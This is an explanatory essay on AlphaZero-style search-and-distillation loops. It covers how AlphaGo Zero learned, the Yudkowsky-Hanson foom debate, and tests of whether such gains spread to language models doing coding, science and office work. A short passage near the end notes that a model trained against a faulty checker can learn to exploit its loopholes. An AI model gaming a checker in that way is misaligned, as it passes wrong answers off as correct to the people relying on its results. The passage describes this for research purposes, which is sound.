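# Could AlphaZero-style capability jumps spread from games to coding, science and office work?

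## What does it mean to reproduce expensive reasoning cheaply?

In AlphaZero-style training, an AI system uses a lot of computation to find good answers, and its developers then train it to give such answers without that computation. Repeating these two steps improves the system. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to build AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi the same way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now trained in a broadly similar way, which raises the question of whether gains as abrupt as those in Go could happen in programming, scientific research and office work.

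### The working parts

A policy is the part of an AI system that maps a situation directly to an action or answer. A Go master who glances at a board and names a move within a second is using something like a policy. So is anyone who hears "seven times eight" and says "fifty-six" without working it out. In a language model, the neural network acts as the policy when it replies without any preliminary work.

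Language models get their first policy from pretraining. Developers feed a network an enormous body of text and adjust the network until it predicts well what comes next. For example, given "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

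Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries things, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. For instance, the model attempts an algebra problem, and a program rewards it if its final number matches the known answer. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

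The program that compares the numbers is a checker, which can be anything that scores an answer. Papers often call this a "verifier". Other examples are the rules of Go once a game is over, a set of software tests, and Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A person or a second model marking essays is also a checker.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Amplification means getting better answers from a model by using more inference compute on each one, whether through longer reasoning, many attempts, or a search through possible moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates longer reasoning with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "a sugar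 cube", while a model that first wrote out its reasoning rejected a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean.

Distillation means training a model to give answers directly that another process needed more computation to find. A developer could train the model that answers immediately on the riddle paired with "a coffee bean", leaving out the reasoning. If trained on only one riddle, the model would just memorise the answer. Developers hope that training on many thousands of riddles will also make it better at ones that weren't in its training data.

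In the industry, "distillation" usually has the narrower meaning of training a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher in this way, and fine-tuning one student reportedly cost about $10,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such copying cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because the better model has to exist already. A distillation loop avoids this limit by using the current model, given extra computation, as its own teacher, so the teacher can improve each time the model does.

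### One round of the loop, in numbers

Take a model that solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of single attempts. Let it try 16 times, and suppose that a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. All 16 attempts fail with probability 0.8^16, or about 0.028, so the model succeeds about 97% of the time. In general, a model that succeeds in a single attempt with probability p succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

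1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model makes 16,000 attempts at 1,000 such problems, the checker accepts about 3,200 answers, covering about 970 of the problems. The developers then train the model on the accepted answers. The model wrote all of these itself, with none coming from a human or a stronger model, and the checker only sorted right from wrong. Suppose this training raises the single-attempt success rate to 40%, and a second round raises it to 60%.

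| | Single attempt | 16 attempts | Attempts needed for 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 97.2% | 16 |
| After one round | 40% | 99.97% | 7 |
| After two rounds | 60% | over 99.99% | 4 |

After one round, the model solves as many problems in seven attempts as it previously did in 16. The 16-attempt column barely changes because there was little room for improvement on these problems. On harder problems, the loop might extend what the model can do at all. If the original model solves a hard problem in 2% of single attempts, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and the checker can pass correct answers that the previous round mostly failed to produce to the next round of training.

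Real loops follow the same outline. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a system that shortens mathematical proofs. In each round, the model writes four simplifications of every proof in a collection of about 145,000. Lean checks which are correct, and the model trains on the shortest correct version if it is at least a fifth shorter than the original. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. *OptProver* (2026) applies a loop to proofs in optimisation, the mathematics of finding best values. Two rounds raised the success rate from 13.25% to 28.75% with one attempt per problem, and from 32% to 50% with 32 attempts. Most of the gain came in the first round. Some of it may have come from the training material rather than the loop, because that material included proofs from two textbooks.

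The arithmetic above flatters the method in two ways. It treats every problem as equally hard, and it assumes a perfect checker.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports a real case similar to the example. Zhou trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with automatically checked rewards and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems of differing difficulty. On the easier set, MATH500, the untrained model was right in 34.5% of single attempts. Given that average, the formula predicts at least one success in 16 attempts 99.9% of the time. The measured rate was only 82.0%, because the average combines problems the model almost always solves with others it almost never does. Training raised the single-attempt rate to 74.1% and the 16-attempt rate to 95.1%, roughly as expected from the loop.

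On the harder set, Omni-MATH, training raised single-attempt success from 10.2% to 25.1%, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved 68.3% of the problems and the untrained one 69.1%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts, but it could not solve more problems overall. Zhou attributes this partly to the small training groups. The model made eight attempts at each problem, so if only one attempt in a hundred is right, 92% of such groups contain no right answer to reward. Training on easier problems can also make right answers to the hard ones even less frequent.

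Researchers disagree about how general this is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems brought modest gains overall but did the most to widen the range of problems the model could solve. Long training on hard problems also caused the model to forget easier material.

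An imperfect checker can miss most of the right answers that amplification finds. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explains that, to succeed, the model must generate a right answer and the checker must rank a right answer first. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), raising the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the researchers chose the final answer by a vote among the attempts or with a scoring model, the same increase in attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

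### Christiano's description of AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published in October 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AlphaGo Zero learns. The program's network proposes promising moves and estimates who will win. The program chooses each move by running 1,600 steps of search, guided by the network. Training then teaches the network to pick the good move without the search. A better network also improves the search, which sets the network a harder target, so in Christiano's words the network "chases this moving target". The process settles only when the search picks the same moves the network would have chosen without it.

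Christiano thought this pattern could apply outside Go. In his version, the policy is a system that answers questions. Calling it many times, first to break a question into pieces and then to answer each piece, might give a better answer than calling it once. Training could then teach the system to give the better answer immediately. He hoped that a model that starts out safe might stay safe if it only learns to reach the conclusions it would have reached by thinking longer.

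In a post on amplifying AI training, OpenAI says that the method behind AlphaGo Zero reinforces a training signal that already exists, whereas Christiano's wider proposal has to build one up, starting from small tasks that people can help with. Go therefore has an advantage, which the 16-attempt example shares because it assumes that a checker already exists.

### What is paid once and what is paid every time

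Sixteen attempts cost about sixteen times as much as one, and that cost recurs with every question, while training is paid for once. If an attempt costs one cent, reaching 97% in the example costs 16 cents per question with the original model and 7 cents with the once-trained model. At a saving of 9 cents per question, a training round that costs $90,000, including all the attempts made during it, pays for itself after a million questions.

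Training may also remove the customer's need for a checker, and this second saving may matter more. To use the 16 attempts, a customer needs a checker that can find the right answer among them. A customer without one gets a single answer, and training has doubled the chance that it is right. The developer still needs a checker during training.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes the lifetime computation of a language model roughly as

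N × D + post-training + d × N × I.

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D the number of tokens (word fragments) in its pretraining text, d the number of questions it answers over its lifetime, and I the number of tokens it generates per answer. For a model of the GPT-4 class, Ord takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 1,000. Answering questions then uses more computation than pretraining after about ten billion questions, or 625 million if the model makes sixteen attempts at each. Distillation moves computation from the last term, which grows with use, to the middle term, which stays fixed.

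### Frontier jumps and cost jumps

A frontier jump is a sudden rise in the best performance any AI system can reach, regardless of price. A cost jump is a sudden fall in the price of an ability AI systems already had.

Results on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles that are easy for people, show both a frontier jump and a later gain in efficiency. OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, a preview of the company's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%, using 172 times the computation of its standard configuration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a "step-function increase". *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the cost at about $4,500 per puzzle for a score of 88%. The same article describes the efficiency gains of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year later, as "stark".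 It is hard to tell from outside how much of that saving came from distillation, since OpenAI also had a year to improve everything else.

Amplification can produce a jump in frontier capability without any distillation, if someone pays for the computation. A single round of distillation mostly lowers the cost of capabilities that amplification had already reached, and Zhou's Omni-MATH result is a nearly pure example of this. A distillation loop can advance the frontier only if the improved model is a better starting point for the next search, as it was in Go.

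The economic effects differ too. Ord argues that if AI systems first match human workers by using a lot of inference compute, they may initially cost more than the workers. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can also run only a hundredth as many copies. A frontier jump of this sort might remain a laboratory demonstration until a cost jump followed.

### The question for paid work

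The domains at issue are software, science and office work, which employ very large numbers of people and produce results that other industries build on. Science here includes mathematics. Few people are paid to do mathematics, but a proof checker such as Lean gives it something close to the final score of a game. Most paid work has no equivalent. A program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and a proof checker can't verify a legal memo.

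Suppose that in one of these domains extra computation reliably improves answers, a checker can recognise the better ones, and training lets the model keep most of the gain without the extra computation. Would ability climb as steeply as it did in Go, and how far would the improvement spread beyond that domain? In the Forethought essay, Ord took AlphaGo Zero as proof that a small team could achieve such a climb, but thought it "not at all clear" that language models would repeat it. Progress might level off after a few rounds of training, or each round might need a much larger network to learn what the search had found. Each round might also take too long, or the engineering might take years.

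## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improve so fast?

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The first player has 361 points to choose from, and a game can last 300 moves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts the number of possible move sequences at about 361^300, far more than there are atoms in the universe. No computer can check them all, and the rules give players no reward for good moves during the game, only a win or loss at the end.

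Strong human players use intuition to pick out the few moves worth considering and, often, to tell who is winning long before the game ends. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to make both kinds of guess, a search to correct them, and a training step to build the corrections into the network.

### One network, two outputs

The network's input is the position of the stones now and over the previous seven turns, plus whose turn it is. Its first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Its second output, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. A value of +1 means a certain win, −1 a certain loss and 0 an even game.

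Earlier versions of AlphaGo had separate networks for the two jobs and, according to DeepMind (2017), first trained on thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero began with random settings, so at first both outputs were meaningless.

### 1,600 simulations before each move

AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the probability P that the network gave the move, the number of times N that the search has tried it, and the average value Q of the positions it led to. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a simulation that works like this:

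1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position, giving p and v.
3. The program adds the position to the tree and stores p as the starting probabilities of the moves available there.
4. The program goes back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it raises N by one and updates Q to include the new v, counting a good result for one player as a bad one for the other.

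The score in the first step is

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where "total visits" counts all the simulations that have gone through the position, and the constant c sets how adventurous the search is. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus, which starts high for moves the network likes and shrinks each time the search tries them. A neglected move's bonus slowly grows as the total rises, so the search eventually comes back to it. Early on, the network's opinion decides where the search looks. Later, the results do.

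Older Go programs judged a new position by playing the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from. AlphaGo Zero judges the position with v instead, so its search doesn't have to play the game to the end.

During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, in which each move's probability was its share of the visits. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picked moves at random according to π so that its games would differ. After that it played the most visited move. It also mixed some random noise into P at the start of each search, so that the search might try even moves to which the network had given a very low probability.

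### One position, worked through

In this simplified example with invented numbers, a position early in a game has only three moves, A, B and C. The network gives A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0, every one through B returns +0.2 (a 60% chance of winning), and every one through C returns −0.2. The value of c is 1, and Q is 0 for moves the search hasn't tried.

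The first three simulations go to A, the move to which the network gives the highest probability. A's score is then 0 + 0.7 × √3 / 4, or 0.30, while B's is 0 + 0.2 × √3 / 1, or 0.35. The fourth simulation therefore goes to B, which turns out to be better than A. The visits then build up as follows.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits after 10 simulations | After 100 | After 1,600 | Share of visits (π) |
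|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 6 | 30 | about 135 | 8% |
| B | 20% | 4 | 68 | about 1,455 | 91% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 2 | about 10 | 1% |

After 10 simulations the search still ranks A above B, but by 100 it ranks B higher. The program plays B, finishes the game, and stores the position with π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if not.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce

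(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.1 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. A single result is weak evidence about a position, since the winner may have blundered and been lucky later, but over many games v approaches the average result. The second term shrinks as p approaches π. In the example it is 1.52 before training and would be 0.33 if p matched π. In the last term, θ is all the adjustable values in the network, and c is 0.0001, a different constant from the one in the search. This term keeps the values small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

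Suppose training changes the network's probabilities for this position to 40% for A, 55% for B and 5% for C. A new search of 1,600 simulations would then visit A about 75 times instead of 135, and could use the roughly 60 simulations this frees up to look further ahead along B. If it finds something there that the first search missed, the network can learn from it.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows AlphaZero's search at one point in a chess game against the program Stockfish. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but, after more simulations, settled on pushing another to d5.

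This arrangement gets a lot of training material out of each game. A network trained only on the final result would have to work out which of its 200 or so moves deserved the credit. The search supplies a target for every move, usually a much stronger choice than the network's own.

### Three days, then forty

In the first of two training runs, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After three hours it was playing for immediate captures, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It took much longer to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn early on.

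After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread across many machines.

DeepMind fit 4.9 million games into three days by running many of them at the same time. If a game averaged 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years. Jang says that by 2020 an open-source program called KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40, and that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

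AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, so the loop explains only part of its win. Silver and colleagues tested old and new designs on the same set of games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. Elo is a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of self-play. The researchers trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training.

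The second run trained a network about twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

### How much of the search became cheap?

Silver and colleagues also entered the bare network from the 40-day run in a tournament, where it played whichever move had the highest p, without any search. It was rated 3,055. The same network with search was rated 5,185. The usual Elo formula gives the weaker player's chance of winning as

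1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

For a gap of 2,130 points, the formula gives about 1 in 200,000. The table shows the results for all the AlphaGo versions in the tournament.

| Opponent | Elo rating | Hardware | Bare network's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | about 1 in 210,000 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | about 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | about 1 in 52 |
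| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | about 37% |

AlphaGo Fan used search and 176 graphics chips to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Two years later, a network choosing moves without search was nearly as good. Playing at about that level now took far less computation, but the network alone was still much weaker than the best Go programs of its time.

The smallest odds in the table are extrapolations, since nobody played the hundreds of thousands of games needed to check them. The formula works well for smaller rating gaps. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 games in 100 against AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. The tournament also allowed five seconds per move, about 12 times as long as in training, so the bare network faced a much deeper search than the one it had learned from.

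In the Forethought essay, Ord treats the end of the 40 days as a plateau, where this network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. If so, the loop stopped while search was still adding a great deal, well before the point Christiano described, where search adds nothing.

### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it Expert Iteration and tried it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. A slow "expert", the tree search, chooses moves, and a fast "apprentice", the network, learns to imitate them and then guides the next round of search.

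The initial expert had no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by random play. An apprentice network trained on 400,000 of its moves won 87 of 162 games against it, so in this case the network had learned to play essentially as well as the search.

The researchers then let the apprentice network guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original expert, though consulting the network made each search take twice as long. Without the network, a search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts.

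The Hex apprentice matched its expert, while AlphaGo Zero's network remained far weaker than its search. One likely reason is that the first Hex expert was weak, with only random play to judge positions by, whereas a strong network guided AlphaGo Zero's search. According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of the loop depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice can match the expert. The apprentice can learn little from an expert that is only slightly better, and one that is far better may be too hard to copy.

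Copying can also fail. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari video games, in which a network trained on 800,000 moves chosen by search still played far worse than the search. Their own success depended partly on what they trained the network to copy. They trained one network only on the move the search had picked, and another on how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was roughly 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can concentrate on decisions where a mistake matters more. AlphaGo Zero was also trained on visit counts.

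### One recipe for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero followed within two months and removed some of the parts that were specific to Go. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not generate the extra examples. It also allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

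Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board, seemed less suited to the method than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) explains that the network's design suits Go because the same local patterns matter all over the board, whereas a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move. The network also needed outputs for 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi.

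AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after two. In Go, it took 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

AlphaZero's lead over the best existing programs varied a lot between games. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In chess, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Chess programs had already been superhuman for two decades, and strong players draw so often that the Elo gaps between them are small. A method can therefore learn equally fast in two fields but improve on the best existing system much less in one of them.

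The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. It was general in a limited sense. DeepMind used the same training method for Go and chess but trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so no skill carried over from one to the other. In 2017, people already disagreed about whether the method would also work on problems outside games.

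### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players of Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. These games are small enough that a player could learn to play perfectly on the largest board in under three hours on a single graphics card.

On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about 15 times less search. With 100 times as much training, a player that searched one position before each move could match one that searched 225 (15²). Search can't fall below one position, because a player must look at the current position at least once.

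More training can replace some search at the same strength, but a player with more training will usually be stronger still if it also searches, at least until it reaches perfect play. It isn't safe to apply the exchange rate between training and search to Go, where perfect play is far out of reach.

Jones expected that performance might show "spikes" as players discovered key insights, but found none. Between random and perfect play, the best players gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones notes that a much simpler game, pointed out by Christiano, has the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex player's strength depends on how many strategies it has tried, though Jones says the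 match may be a coincidence.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found comparable scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Silver and colleagues also reported smooth learning in Go. Smooth improvement can still look like a sudden jump to outsiders if a laboratory increases computation tenfold several times within days and announces only the result.

### What the method took from board games

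AlphaGo Zero used no records of human games, but it relied heavily on features of Go. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

The rules of Go serve as an exact simulator. The search needs the board position that would follow a sequence of moves, and applying the rules produces it instantly and without error. Even 50 moves ahead, the simulated board is exactly the one those moves would produce, although the network's estimate of who is winning there may still be wrong.

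The final score of a Go game is certain, and calculating it takes very little computation. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, but a program can't rely on such an agreement, so DeepMind trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply mechanically. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* points out that someone eventually wins every game, which keeps the network's judgments from drifting away from reality. Someone wins even when both sides play at random, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from in its very first game.

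Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who only played Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn little. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so one side always won and the other lost, however well or badly it played. By contrast, Zhou's language model could fail every attempt in a group at a hard problem, leaving no success to reward.

The program can list every legal move, and there are few of them. Go has at most 362, including passing, so the network can give each one a probability, and 1,600 simulations are enough to compare the most promising moves. The network for shogi has 11,259 outputs, which still fit in a single list, and only a small fraction of those moves are legal in any one position.

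Finally, the program can play as often and as fast as the hardware allows. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, and thousands of games can run at once. No one has to supply materials, wait for a result or repair damage after a loss, so it didn't matter that AlphaGo Zero played its early games very badly.

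## What would show that the method is general and not special to games?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing about AI since 2008, and they drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero when DeepMind published it in October 2017. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought that an AI system might one day improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, which the two men called "foom". Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this was unlikely.

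### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) understood Hanson to expect gradual change because a capable AI system needs a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components. On this view, many companies have to build these over a long time, so no single laboratory can pull far ahead.

Players had developed Go tactics over centuries. DeepMind discarded all of them and got a stronger program, which it built alone using a standard type of network. In about two years, Go programs went from being unable to challenge a professional to being far stronger than any human player, without any AI system redesigning itself.

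Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But people took centuries to learn Go even though the game has no hidden information. He suggested that if people learn that slowly even then, AI may not need long to catch up with the knowledge they have built up in other fields either.

The argument is strongest when it compares forecasts. Someone who believed that progress needs many parts from many contributors should have been surprised by AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky says it surprised even him, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the gains. *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, supports his side. It identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows, and AlphaGo Zero consists almost entirely of those two methods.

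If Yudkowsky is right, later systems should handle more domains without becoming more complicated, and should depend less on human knowledge.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as algorithms that sort lists and linear regression, which makes predictions from tables of numbers. AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems need a complicated combination of tools, and managing that combination is usually the hard part. In payroll software, for example, sorting employees by name is trivial, while the tax rules, exceptions and links to other systems take years of work.

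In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that most of the value in any toolkit comes from its many specific tools and only a little from the most general ones, and that innovation generally follows the same pattern. The record speed of locomotives, for instance, rose through many small improvements and a few larger ones. He agreed that AlphaGo was a "lump", but thought computing had produced similar lumps for 70 years. He also recalled an analysis in which progress in Go looked unusually fast when plotted against time, but normal when plotted against the computation spent on it.

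Hanson's best point is that a tool's mastery of one narrow task is little evidence of how many tools we would need for all the tasks in an economy. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he wrote that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need a lot more. The same post quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who disagreed. Shah thought recent AI had shown that a single network trained on a whole task outperforms a system with separately designed parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language.

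If Hanson is right, each new domain should need a lot of engineering of its own, and a breakthrough in one should do little for the others.

### Why they could not settle it

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions written after the release of GPT-4, gives Hanson a slight lead overall. One simple type of network worked across many domains, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but it needed vast amounts of human writing and computation, which fits Hanson's. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, also needed human games to get started.

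The review concludes that neither man's predictions about whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge were clear enough for him to claim victory. The two men had never agreed on how much engineering would count as "simple" or how many domains would count as "general".

Investors have since bet that the method is general. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe's history.

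### Three hypotheses

Skill transfer means that training in one domain makes the model better in others. A model that practises mathematics might learn to check each step and abandon a failing approach, and then do the same when reviewing a contract. If so, the model could improve even in domains without a checker, because it can train in others.

If only the recipe transfers, the same training method works in many domains, but developers have to repeat the training in each. AlphaZero is the model case. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm for any two-player strategy game, but it needed separate training for each one. For office work, developers would need practice problems and a usable checker for tax, new ones for insurance claims, and so on.

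Under the closed-domain hypothesis, the method works only where the model has all the information it needs and a program can check the result exactly. Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that a game has a clear goal, which is to win. *RLPR* (2025) says that training language models with automatically checked rewards works only in domains with robust checkers. Missing information is a separate obstacle. A Go player can see everything they need on the board, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it without hearing or reading them from other people.

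Mathematics with a proof checker counts as a closed domain here, so all three hypotheses allow for spectacular success in it.

Skill transfer would clearly support Yudkowsky's view. Recipe transfer could support either his view or Hanson's, depending on how much work each new domain takes. If a small team can add a domain in a week, the economy's variety would do little to slow the spread. Hanson's picture is about right if each domain takes a specialist company three years.

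### Five tests

**Does the recipe work in a new domain with little special engineering?** Ideally, the developers change only the practice problems and the checker, and record how long that took. AlphaZero passed an early test of this kind with chess. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post had doubted that the method would suit a game where fast calculation matters more than subtle judgement. Because chess is as closed as Go, the result was good evidence only that the recipe transfers between board games.

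**Does the gain remain at a fixed inference budget?** Suppose a model solves 30% of problems using 1,000 tokens on each, and after training solves 50% using 8,000. The researchers should also test the trained model with a limit of 1,000 tokens per problem. If it then scores 32%, nearly all of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

**Does the gain appear in domains that were not trained on?** Experimenters have to keep the test domains out of training entirely, as *REASONING GYM* (2025) does in its tests of transfer. They should also vary one thing at a time. If mathematics training uses an exact checker and essay training uses a grading model, a difference in transfer could come from the subject or the checker. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) deals with this by keeping the training method fixed and trying different combinations of subject and reward.

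The choice of test domains also matters. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science questions, all with answers that a program can check. Transfer among these domains would not show that the gains extend to work a program can't check, such as writing a legal memo.

One sign would be that further rounds of training keep raising scores without new human data. The first round may only bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If scores go from 20% to 40% to 60%, the loop is working, but if they go from 20% to 40% to 41%, it has probably run out of abilities to bring out. New practice problems written by people count as human data, even if no person supplies the answers.

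A general method would have to keep producing gains when its checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. If a model gets 20 of 100 attempts right, the checker accepts those 20 and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 29% of the answers accepted for training are wrong. On harder problems, where the model gets only 2 of 100 right, the checker accepts those 2 and about 10 wrong ones, so 83% are wrong. The same checker can therefore be good enough for routine work but useless on the hard problems that a frontier jump would have to come from.

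These figures assume that the checker's errors are random. If it always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training can teach the model to give that kind of answer more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty checkers, notes that a model too weak to find such a loophole can't exploit it. A method that passes this test with a small model may therefore fail with a better one.

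| Test | Skill transfer | Recipe transfer only | Closed domains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a new domain with little engineering | Yes | Yes, after separate training | Only if the domain is closed |
| Gain remains at a fixed inference budget | Yes, including in some untrained domains | Yes, in trained domains | Yes, in closed domains |
| Gain appears in untrained domains | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
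| Further rounds add more without new human data | Yes, and untrained domains keep improving | Yes, in trained domains | Yes, in closed domains |
| Gain survives an imperfect checker | Yes, or training can use a domain with a better one | Yes, if the checker is reasonably good | No |

Only gains in untrained domains would clearly favour skill transfer over the other two hypotheses. To separate recipe transfer from the closed-domain hypothesis, researchers have to train models in open domains, such as office work, using the kind of checker available there. Success in mathematics over many rounds at a fixed budget would show that the loop works for language models, but it would be consistent with all three hypotheses.

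### Other explanations for a gain

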